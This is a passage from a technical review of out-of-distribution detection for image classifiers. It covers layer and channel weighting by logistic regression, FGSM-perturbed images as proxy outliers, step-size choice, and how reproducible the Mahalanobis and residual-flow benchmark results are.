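The fit needs negative examples. If every image is in-distribution, every $p_i - t_i$ is negative, so increasing the bias always lowers the loss, which approaches zero whatever the weights are. The resulting detector accepts everything. When the examples include outliers, a larger bias raises the loss on those outliers. Minimising the loss then raises a layer's weight if that layer separates the images that the current weights misjudge. The negatives can be real outliers or proxies, such as the adversarially perturbed training images that Erdil and colleagues use.

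### A worked example

Suppose an image has standardised scores of −0.2, −2.5 and −0.4 at three layers, and the fitted bias is 1.0. The table compares learned weights with equal weights that have the same total.

| Layer | Score | Learned weight | Contribution | Equal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.533 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.2 | −3.00 | 0.533 | −1.33 |
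| 3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.533 | −0.21 |
| Sum plus bias | | | −2.10 | | −0.65 |
| Probability of being in-distribution | | | 0.11 | | 0.34 |

The lower probability alone does not prove that the learned weights detect this image better. The logistic function always rises with $z$, so it does not change the ranking of images, and therefore does not change the AUROC or the detection rate at 5% false alarms. Changing the bias or multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged, so detection depends only on the ratios between the weights.

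A fairer comparison uses the share of in-distribution images that would get an even lower sum. If their three scores are independent and normally distributed, that share is 0.6% with the learned weights and 3.7% with equal weights. Both detectors would flag the image at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only the one with learned weights would flag it at 1%.

The learned weights lose their advantage when an outlier shows up at a different layer. With scores of −2.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the equal weights give the same result as before. The learned weights give a probability of 0.49, and a fifth of in-distribution images would have a lower sum.

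The probability also depends on the share of outliers among the examples used for fitting. If half of those examples were outliers but only 1% of inputs in real use are, the first image's probability of being in-distribution is 92%, not 11%. A threshold set using held-out in-distribution images therefore works better than a fixed cut-off such as 0.5.

### What combining layers gained in the 2018 benchmark

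Lee and colleagues give each layer one weight and expect fitting to set the weights of uninformative layers close to zero. The table gives their full results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers.

| Layers | Pixel step | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | No | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Last only | Yes | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| All | No | 91.5% | 98.4% |
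| All | Yes | 96.4% | 99.1% |

Combining the layers reduced the share of missed outliers from 45.5% to 8.5%, and the pixel step alone reduced it to 7.7%. Using both reduced it to 3.6%. If the two reductions were independent, the figure would be about 1.5%, so the two techniques partly catch the same outliers.

Lee and colleagues tuned the weights and the pixel step on real images of house numbers, so someone without such images could not have reproduced this detector.

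### One weight per layer or one per channel

Erdil and colleagues give every channel its own weight. A detector that scores five layers with 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels would then have 1,024 weights, instead of five with one weight per layer.

The regression can use dependence between channels. Suppose two channel scores have a correlation of 0.8 and each have a standard deviation of 1, for both in-distribution images and outliers. Outliers score 1 lower on channel A and the same on channel B. If the scores are Gaussian, channel A alone gives an AUROC of 76%. Channel B alone cannot separate outliers from in-distribution images, but subtracting 0.8 times its score from A's removes much of their shared variation and raises the AUROC to 88%. The regression can find this negative weight because it fits both channels together. The regression still misses unusual combinations of values that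 leave each channel's own score unchanged.

A negative weight is also risky, because if a different outlier lowers the score of channel B, the detector treats the image as more typical. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) avoids this risk by allowing only non-negative layer weights, but gives up gains like the one in the example. The Mahalanobis score needs negative weights less within a layer, since its covariance matrix already accounts for dependence between channels and comes from in-distribution data alone.

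Erdil and colleagues compared kernel densities for whole layers with those for single channels, using weights learned from adversarial proxies in both cases. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. iSUN is another set of scene photographs.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, layers | CIFAR-10, channels | CIFAR-100, layers | CIFAR-100, channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.6% | 93.5% | 75.9% | 82.5% |
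| TinyImageNet | 94.9% | 91.6% | 65.9% | 92.4% |
| LSUN | 97.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 96.3% |
| iSUN | 96.2% | 92.7% | 66.5% | 93.9% |

Channels did much better than layers on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Gaussian models gave a similar result on CIFAR-100, where the detection rate for LSUN was 71.3% with layers and 94.9% with channels. Erdil and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate density estimates. However, moving from layers to channels also multiplied the number of weights, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

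### Regularisation and cross-validation

With so many weights, a good fit to the examples is weak evidence of a good detector. If 2,000 examples, the number Lee and colleagues used, had random labels, a weighted sum of 1,024 scores plus a bias could separate the two groups perfectly about 87% of the time, provided the scores have no exact linear relationships. With five layer scores, the chance would be practically zero. Proxies made from training images are easy to produce, so a builder can use far more than 2,000 examples. This reduces errors due to chance, but the weights can still adapt to peculiarities that all the proxies share and real outliers lack.

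Perfect separation causes another problem. Doubling all the weights and the bias then moves every probability closer to its label, so the loss keeps falling and the weights grow without limit. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights, commonly

$$L_\lambda = L + \lambda \sum_\ell w_\ell^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also helps with repeated scores. If two scores were identical for all the examples, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) would give the same sums. Their squares add up to 1, 0.5 and 41, so the penalty favours sharing the weight equally. The choice matters as soon as an outlier affects the two scores differently. If it lowers only the second score by 1, the weights (5, −4) raise the sum by 4, whereas equal sharing lowers it by 0.5.

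Standardising the scores is essential when the regression penalises squared weights. Without the penalty, a score whose values are 100 times smaller gets a weight 100 times larger, and the predictions stay the same. But the penalty on that weight would be 10,000 times larger, so the regression would suppress the score merely because of its units.

Minimising the penalised loss on the fitting examples would always select the smallest $\lambda$, so the builder uses cross-validation instead. This splits the examples into, for example, five parts, fits the weights on four and measures the loss on the fifth, repeating until each part has served once as the test. The builder keeps the $\lambda$ with the lowest average loss. Nested cross-validation, which Lee and colleagues use, makes such choices in an inner loop and measures performance on separate images in an outer loop, so the choice doesn't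 inflate the measured performance. Both procedures test the detector on new images of the same kind as the negatives in the fit, so they can reveal that the weights fit particular images too closely, but not that the negatives are the wrong kind.

### How much learned weights help

Fitting the weights can bring only a small gain over equal weights. Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted weights to detect both X-rays with pacemakers and X-rays of women, using a network trained only on X-rays of men without support devices. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of outliers flagged and the share of in-distribution images accepted. Equal weights reached 67.6% without the last hidden layer, and fitted weights reached 68.1%. In a test with artificial marks, the best weights for grey squares made white rings harder to detect.

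The gain was larger when the detector combined different kinds of score. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, fitted one logistic regression to three kinds of score at each of four layers to detect adversarial attacks. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and the DeepFool attack, the combination reached an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 85.2% for the best single kind of score. It also had the highest AUROC in most of their 24 tests. In these tests, the weights were fitted on the same attack that produced the test images. Weights fitted on a different attack could perform far worse. When they fitted the weights for a CIFAR-100 DenseNet on FGSM images and tested them on an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, the combination's AUROC was 60.3%, compared with 98.1% for the Mahalanobis scores alone.

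Weights fitted with real outliers also depend on the images used for fitting. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one outlier dataset at a time. The fit gave more weight to early layers for some microscope images of tumour tissue, to middle layers for some frames from surgical videos and to late layers for ImageNet. Two sets of near outliers for ImageNet also led to different weights.

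This helps explain why the multi-layer detector of Lee and colleagues ranks so differently across benchmarks. It came first among 24 detectors in the medical tests of *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), with an AUROC of 96.1% on near outliers. The same Mahalanobis score at the second-to-last layer alone reached 78.6%. Gutbrod and colleagues call the result potentially misleading, because the detector benefits from differences in equipment and staining that early layers pick up. It did much worse when the tissue came from the same scanner and institution as the training data and differed only in tumour type. On ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 54.4% for this detector.

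Its results vary even on the same benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports an AUROC of 60.4% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, far below the softmax baseline's 88.0%. Krumpl and colleagues' results on the same two outlier sets average 85.5%. Both tests used ResNet-18 networks from the same benchmark, so the difference probably comes from how each group fitted the weights and settings.

### Choosing a single layer instead

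A detector that uses only the best layer needs no weights. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) train a one-class support vector machine at each layer. This model learns a boundary around the in-distribution features without seeing any outliers. They then measure each layer's errors on one outlier dataset and keep the layer with the fewest.

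The method still needs outliers, but only to choose one layer from a short list, which limits overfitting. For a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best with each of four outlier datasets. Abdelzad and colleagues used the ninth for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, without a pixel step, the detector identified 92.1% of TinyImageNet images and 95.6% of house-number images as outliers. They compared it with a Mahalanobis detector that used only a late layer, so their results do not show whether one well-chosen layer beats a weighted combination.

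The best layer can also vary with the type of outlier. In the ResNet of Anthony and Kamnitsas, pacemakers and X-rays of women were easiest to detect at different depths, and grey squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers. They therefore propose a separate detector for each of four stages of the network, and an image is flagged if its score is atypical at any stage. This reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% in the test where fitted weights reached 68.1%, although they chose the four thresholds using the outliers themselves. False alarms also accumulate across detectors. Four independent detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would together flag 18.5% of in-distribution images, so each would have to stay below about 1.3% to keep the total at 5%.

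## How are adversarially perturbed images used as proxy outliers?

Fitting a weight for every layer or channel requires negative examples. A developer without real outliers can make some by altering in-distribution images with an adversarial attack, a technique researchers first developed to fool neural networks. The attack changes every pixel slightly but can change the network's activations a great deal.

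### Adversarial examples and FGSM

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which follows from a linear approximation of the loss. They moved each pixel value by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record.

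Let $L(x, y)$ be the training loss for an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the $i$-th pixel value. For a small change $\eta$ to the image,

$$L(x+\eta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i \eta_i\, g_i$$

Suppose that no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, by choosing $\eta_i = \varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $\eta_i = -\varepsilon$ where it is negative. This gives

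$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

and the loss rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Implementations then clip the result so that every pixel stays within its valid range, such as 0 to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

A linear function with three inputs shows how the changes add up. If the weights are 1, −2 and 0.5 and the step is 0.1, the inputs move by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the output rises by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the same three weights repeated across all of them, a step of 0.001 would raise the output by 3.58. Moving each input up or down by 0.001 at random would typically shift the output by about 0.07, because most of the changes would cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise often has no effect on the loss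 and sometimes lowers it.

For logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change that the limit allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, a step of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the method only approximates this change, but a step of 0.1 still made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images and give the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The network is confidently wrong about such images, as it is about many real outliers.

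Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and in the paper's tests, clean images and their FGSM-perturbed copies lay on different linear pieces. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. These results weaken the linear explanation, but FGSM can still be used because it only needs to raise the loss, even if the increase differs from what linearity predicts.

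### From detecting attacks to detecting outliers

The idea of fitting a detector on perturbed images comes from research on catching the attacks themselves. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, scored each layer by how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it:

$$d(x) = \frac{k}{\ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)} + \dots + \ln\dfrac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}$$

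Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of normal images. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value means the number of neighbours grows quickly with distance, as it does in a high-dimensional space.

Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial examples. Natural images occupy a small, lower-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually pushes an image slightly off that part, and the image's neighbours then lie in many different directions from it.

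The detector was trained on normal images and two altered copies of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same magnitude. A classifier used the scores from every layer to separate the adversarial copies from the other two groups. The noisy copies counted as normal because a network should tolerate random noise, and the detector should not mistake it for an attack.

Lee and colleagues adopted much of this procedure, including the regression over layer scores, but also used it to tune outlier detectors, with adversarial images standing in for real outliers such as house numbers or scenes. This requires the attack to disturb the same layers that real outliers do, which nothing in the original work guarantees. The signal does not always transfer even between attacks. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces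 of Adversarial Examples*, found the neighbour-based score ineffective for adversarial images made with a different network.

### The recipe

A builder needs the trained network, its training images with their labels, and some held-out in-distribution images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the detection scores on clean training images. For the Mahalanobis score, this means computing the class means and the covariance at each layer. For channel densities, it means storing the channel averages.
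2. Take a set of labelled in-distribution images and make an FGSM copy of each.
3. Run the clean images and the copies through the network, and compute every detection score for both.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these scores, with clean images as positives ($t_i = 1$) and perturbed copies as negatives ($t_i = 0$).
5. Compute the confidence values of clean images that no earlier step used, and set the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it.

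The builder can then discard the proxies. The network never changes, unlike in adversarial training, where researchers retrain it on perturbed images to make it resist attacks. A perturbed copy counts as a negative whether or not the network misclassifies it, because the regression uses the detection scores, not the predicted label.

Lee and colleagues and Erdil and colleagues both follow this outline, but they perturb different images and use the proxies to tune different things.

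| | Lee and colleagues | Erdil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images perturbed to fit the weights | In-distribution validation images | Training images |
| Weights | One per layer | One per channel |
| Other settings chosen with proxies | Size of the pixel step applied to test inputs | Kernel width of each channel, FGSM step size |

Erdil and colleagues set each channel's kernel width through the number of neighbours $k$. For channel $c$ of layer $l$, they choose

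$$k_{lc} = \arg\max_k \left[\sum_{x} \hat p_{lc}(x) - \sum_{x'} \hat p_{lc}(x')\right]$$

where $x$ runs over clean images held out from the densities and $x'$ over their perturbed copies. Take the earlier example of a channel with the training values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and suppose that a clean image has the value 1.05 and its perturbed copy 1.6. The gap between their scores is 0.001 with a kernel width of 0.02, 0.75 with a width of 0.2 and 0.07 with a width of 2, so the rule picks 0.2. A weaker attack that moved the value only to 1.1 would leave a much smaller gap and might favour another width.

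### Why perturbed images might stand in for outliers

Adversarially perturbed images take little work to make. Erdil and colleagues describe them as free, since they come from images the builder already has. They do take some computation, but FGSM needs only one gradient per image. Perturbing the whole training set takes about as much work as one pass of training, and Lee and colleagues trained their ResNet for 200 passes.

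A regression trained to separate CIFAR images from one collection of outliers can exploit that collection's peculiarities, such as its colours or how its photographs were resized. Avoiding outside data also avoids this problem, because a clean image and its FGSM copy show the same object against the same background. Any difference between their scores must come from the perturbation, which strongly affects the network even though a person may not notice it.

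The proxies need to lower the same channel scores as real outliers, but they don't have to look like them, because the regression uses channel scores, not images. Erdil and colleagues checked this by using each channel's score on its own to detect perturbed images and four sets of real outliers. With a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC followed a similar trend in all five cases, lower in the early channels and higher in the late ones. With a CIFAR-100 network, the trend for perturbed images matched most but not all of the outlier sets. This is encouraging evidence that the weights can transfer, but it is incomplete because the regression also uses how channels vary together, which a test of one channel at a time cannot measure.

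### How large should the step be?

If the step is very small, the perturbed copies remain typical images. For example, if it lowers a standardised score by 0.1 on average, that score separates clean from perturbed images with an AUROC of only about 53%, and the fitted weights mostly reflect chance. If the step lowers the score by 10 at every layer, any single layer separates the two groups almost perfectly. The examples then provide little information about which layers are useful, and the penalty on large weights largely determines how the regression distributes weight among them.

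Erdil and colleagues tested five step sizes. The table gives the resulting detection rates at 5% false alarms for their channel-wise detector.

| FGSM step | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 48.0% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 82.7% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 91.6% | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 86.3% |
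| 5 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 56.6% | 69.0% |

The middle step size worked best in three of the four columns, and for both sets of scene photographs with both networks. The exception was CIFAR-10 with house numbers, where the largest step worked best. For TinyImageNet with the CIFAR-100 network, the detection rate nearly halved at the smallest step. The Mahalanobis detector, which has far fewer weights, was less sensitive in that case, with a detection rate between 73% and 77% at all five sizes, but for house numbers its rate ranged from 63% to 85%.

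A builder without outliers cannot make such a table, so they must choose the step size another way. Erdil and colleagues chose it by performance on held-out adversarial images. If the builder tests each detector on proxies made with its own step size, detectors with the largest step sizes will tend to score best because their proxies are easiest to detect. Testing every detector on the same mixture of step sizes would be fairer, but it would still measure how well each detector finds perturbed images rather than real outliers.

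Step sizes from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on how the network's inputs are scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. On pixels that run from 0 to 255, a step of 0.1 would be invisible.

The effect on the network's accuracy is a more comparable measure of strength. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a larger step fools the model more often but is easier for a person to see. The effect also depends on the training data. Lee and colleagues tested attack detection using FGSM images with an average change of 0.21 for all three DenseNets. Accuracy fell from 95% to 20% for CIFAR-10 and from 78% to 5% for CIFAR-100, but only from 96% to 56% for SVHN. Setting the step separately for each image can even this out. For example, Craighero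 and colleagues define FGSM with the smallest step that changes the predicted class.

### One step or several

The basic iterative method (BIM) applies FGSM repeatedly with a smaller step $\alpha$:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_n} L(x_n,y)\big)\Big)$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The method recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow the loss where the linear approximation fails. It reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 DenseNet to zero with an average change of 0.22, about the same as for FGSM.

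Stronger attacks do not necessarily produce better proxies. Craighero and colleagues compared the layers of three DenseNets and found that middle layers were best at detecting FGSM images, while the last layer was generally best at detecting images from BIM, a stronger attack. A regression fitted on BIM images would therefore tend to rely on the last layer and miss outliers that are detectable mainly in earlier layers.

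Lee and colleagues tested how well weights fitted on FGSM images detect other attacks. For BIM, the AUROC was less than two percentage points lower than with weights fitted on BIM itself, for all six networks. But for DeepFool on a ResNet trained on SVHN, it was 72.2%, compared with 95.7% for weights fitted on DeepFool. Their outlier detector and that of Erdil and colleagues both use plain FGSM to make the proxies, which also requires the least computation.

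### Which images to perturb

Training images are plentiful, but they tend to lie closer to the class means than new images do. Under the Gaussian model, the size of this bias depends mainly on the number of training images. For a layer with 512 channels, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a training image from its own class mean averages exactly 512. With 50,000 training images in 100 classes, new in-distribution images would average about 519, which is a small difference relative to the standard deviation of 32. With only 5,000 images in ten classes, they would average about 573, almost two standard deviations above 512. In that case, the regression would learn to separate perturbed images from images unusually close to their class means. Setting the threshold on held-out images would restore the false-alarm rate but would not correct the regression weights.

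Direct reuse of training images affects the densities of Erdil and colleagues less. Each density contains only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, and each of these adds just 0.0002 to its own score, which matters only if the kernel is so narrow that almost no other image contributes. However, the network has trained on all 50,000 images, and its activations may differ between these and new images. Perturbing held-out images, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids both problems but leaves fewer examples for fitting the weights, which is a minor loss when there are only a handful of layers to weight but a serious one when there are a thousand channels.

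### Gradient steps on test inputs

Two other outlier detection techniques also change pixel values according to the sign of a gradient, but they do this to test inputs and don't create training examples.

| | FGSM proxies | Preprocessing | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images changed | In-distribution images, while building the detector | Every test input | Every test input |
| Direction of the step | Raises the classification loss | Raises the detection score | Lowers the detection score |
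| Needs the correct label | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the changed image | Negative example for the regression | Source of the final score | Search for the lowest score nearby |

Lee and colleagues add ODIN's preprocessing step, which changes the pixels of the input image, to the Mahalanobis score. Separately for each layer, the detector finds the nearest class mean, changes the original image to reduce the Mahalanobis distance to that mean, runs the changed image through the network and recomputes the score. This step slows detection, and it made the Mahalanobis detector the slowest of the six that Erdil and colleagues timed.

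The two techniques are used together when a builder has no outliers. Lee and colleagues try 11 sizes for the preprocessing step, including zero, and use FGSM proxies to choose among them. The chosen size can make detection worse. Zisselman and Tamar tuned their flow-based detector in the same way and compared it with a version without preprocessing. With house numbers as the outliers, preprocessing raised the detection rate from 57.2% to 74.1% for a CIFAR-100 ResNet, but lowered it from 91.3% to 86.1% for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. When they tuned on real outliers instead, preprocessing never lowered the rate by more than half a percentage point.

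PRO (perturbation-rectified out-of-distribution detection) moves the image in the opposite direction. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that small perturbations can lower the scores of outliers more than those of in-distribution images. Training rewards a network for being confident about in-distribution images and their surroundings, but gives it no such reason to be stable around outliers. For a detection score $g$, PRO repeats the step

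$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\, g(x_{t-1})\big)$$

up to seven times and keeps the lowest score it finds, including that of the original image. Suppose an in-distribution image and an outlier both start with a softmax score of 0.95. Over three steps, the first might fall to 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93, and the second to 0.85, 0.70 and 0.78. PRO would give them final scores of 0.93 and 0.70, which a threshold can separate. It keeps the minimum because a step can overshoot and raise the score again, as the outlier's last step does here.

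The direction of the perturbation affects how well near outliers are detected. Preprocessing can raise a near outlier's score along with those of in-distribution images, so the outlier looks typical. Chen and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. The plain softmax score detected 46.9% of the outliers, ODIN detected 23.0%, and PRO with the softmax score detected 61.8%. With a network built to withstand corrupted images, PRO raised the detection rate from 55.1% to 69.1%.

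PRO does not always help. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the detection rate for handwritten digits from 76.4% to 71.3%. On a standard CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the mean rate on near outliers from 45.2% to 43.9%, and it made little difference on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation lowers the scores of in-distribution images more in networks with more classes, so the gap that PRO relies on shrinks.

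## How well do detectors trained on adversarial proxies catch real outliers?

In the 2018 benchmark, detectors tuned on adversarial proxies caught most real outliers, but for some networks they missed far more than detectors tuned on real outliers did. For each of the 18 combinations, Lee and colleagues tuned their multi-layer Mahalanobis detector once with real images from the same dataset as the test outliers and once with FGSM proxies.

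### Proxies compared with real outliers

The table gives the detection rates at 5% false alarms.

| Training data | Outliers | DenseNet, real | DenseNet, FGSM | ResNet, real | ResNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8% | 89.6% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
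| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mean | | 93.4% | 91.1% | 96.0% | 81.3% |

The mean detection rate over all 18 combinations fell from 94.7% with real outliers to 86.2% with proxies, so the detector missed about 2.6 times as many outliers. Five combinations account for 95% of the loss. Three of them involve the CIFAR-100 ResNet, whose detection rate for house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The other two are the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, both with house numbers. In the remaining 13 combinations, the average loss was 0.6 percentage points, and the networks trained on SVHN never lost more than 4.3 points. Someone who has no real outliers cannot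 tell in advance which group their detector will fall into, so the mean is a poor guide to how a single detector will perform.

The results with real outliers are best read as an approximate upper bound, because the regression is trained on 1,000 examples of the same kind of outlier used in the test. A builder who had such examples could instead train a classifier to recognise those outliers. The bound is approximate because FGSM images gave slightly better results than real outliers in two combinations.

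Even when tuned on proxies, the Mahalanobis detector beat the untuned softmax score by at least 15 percentage points in every combination. ODIN gained much less from the same proxies, with a mean detection rate of 60.9%, compared with 48.1% for softmax and 72.0% for ODIN tuned on real outliers. Lee and colleagues state that their detector tuned on proxies outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers, and their detection rates support this in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all have house numbers as outliers. The largest gap is for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the Mahalanobis detector caught 41.9% of outliers and ODIN caught 62.7%.

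### What happened when others repeated the test

Zisselman and Tamar repeated both conditions before comparing the Mahalanobis detector with their residual flow. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet and FGSM proxies, the detector caught 66.5% of house numbers, compared with 41.9% in the original test. For LSUN, the rate fell from 56.6% to 38.4%. The mean over all 18 combinations was 83.8%, close to the original 86.2%, but individual results differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points.

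The ResNets are unlikely to explain these differences, because when Zisselman and Tamar tuned the detector on real outliers, all nine of their ResNet results were within 0.1 percentage points of the originals. The same score, on apparently the same networks, was much less stable with proxies. The DenseNet results were less consistent even with real outliers. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with LSUN, the original rate was 91.4%, the repeat gave 83.6%, and an appendix to the same paper lists 69.4%.

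Erdil and colleagues provide a third run, using the ResNets that Lee and colleagues published, but its detection rates cannot be compared with those of the other runs. For the softmax score on the CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as outliers, both groups report an AUROC of 89.88%. However, Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of 32.5%, while Erdil and colleagues report an error rate of 25.8%, which would mean a detection rate of 74.2%. The softmax score has nothing to tune, so the two groups must have calculated the rate differently. Erdil and colleagues may have swapped the classes, in which case their figure is the share of false alarms when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The rates within Erdil and colleagues' run can still be compared with one another.

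AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so it can be used to compare all three runs. The table also includes the softmax score and the detector tuned on real outliers, both from the original test.

| Training data (ResNet) | Outliers | Softmax | Real outliers | FGSM, Lee and colleagues | FGSM, Zisselman and Tamar | FGSM, Erdil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
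| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2% | 98.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8% | 98.2% | 82.3% | 66.2% | 94.7% |

The three runs agree fairly well for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with LSUN as the outliers, the AUROC was 66.2%, 82.3% or 94.7%, depending on who tuned the detector. The softmax score, the simplest baseline, reached 75.8%. Someone who followed the published recipe could therefore get anything from a very good detector to one that ranks images worse than this baseline.

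The size of the FGSM step explains some of this variation. Erdil and colleagues tried five step sizes, and the Mahalanobis detector's error rate for house numbers with the CIFAR-10 ResNet ranged from 4.3% to 44.3%. But the range was only 25.4% to 32.3% for LSUN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the combination on which the three groups disagree most. Other choices presumably matter too, such as which images to perturb and how large a pixel step to apply to test inputs.

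### Residual flow with proxies

The residual flow replaces the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model of each layer with a learned density. It also did better than that detector when both used proxies in the repeated test. Its mean detection rate over the 18 combinations was 89.6% with the pixel step and 89.0% without it, compared with 83.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. The table shows the CIFAR-100 networks, where the differences are largest.

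| Network | Outliers | Mahalanobis, FGSM | Flow, FGSM, no pixel step | Flow, FGSM, pixel step | Flow, real outliers, pixel step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | SVHN | 48.7% | 59.8% | 48.9% | 84.9% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet | 80.4% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| DenseNet | LSUN | 83.8% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| ResNet | SVHN | 66.5% | 57.2% | 74.1% | 93.0% |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet | 56.7% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 94.6% |
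| ResNet | LSUN | 38.4% | 61.1% | 70.4% | 96.2% |

A better density model reduces the loss from using proxies but does not remove it. For the flow, the mean over all 18 combinations fell from 96.6% with real outliers to 89.6% with proxies. Most of the loss again came from the CIFAR-100 ResNet and from house numbers.

The size of the improvement depends on which Mahalanobis run we compare against. For LSUN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the flow improves on the repeated test by 32.0 percentage points but on the original by only 13.8. The flow with the pixel step does worse than the original results in three combinations, all with DenseNets. For example, it detected 90.0% of CIFAR-10 images as outliers for the SVHN DenseNet, while Lee and colleagues detected 97.5%.

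Zisselman and Tamar write that their method outperforms the Mahalanobis detector in all tested cases. With proxies, neither version of their flow does this in every case. The version with the pixel step does worse than Mahalanobis in two cases, and the version without it does worse for house numbers with the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Their claim holds only if someone picks the better version for each case, which requires real outliers.

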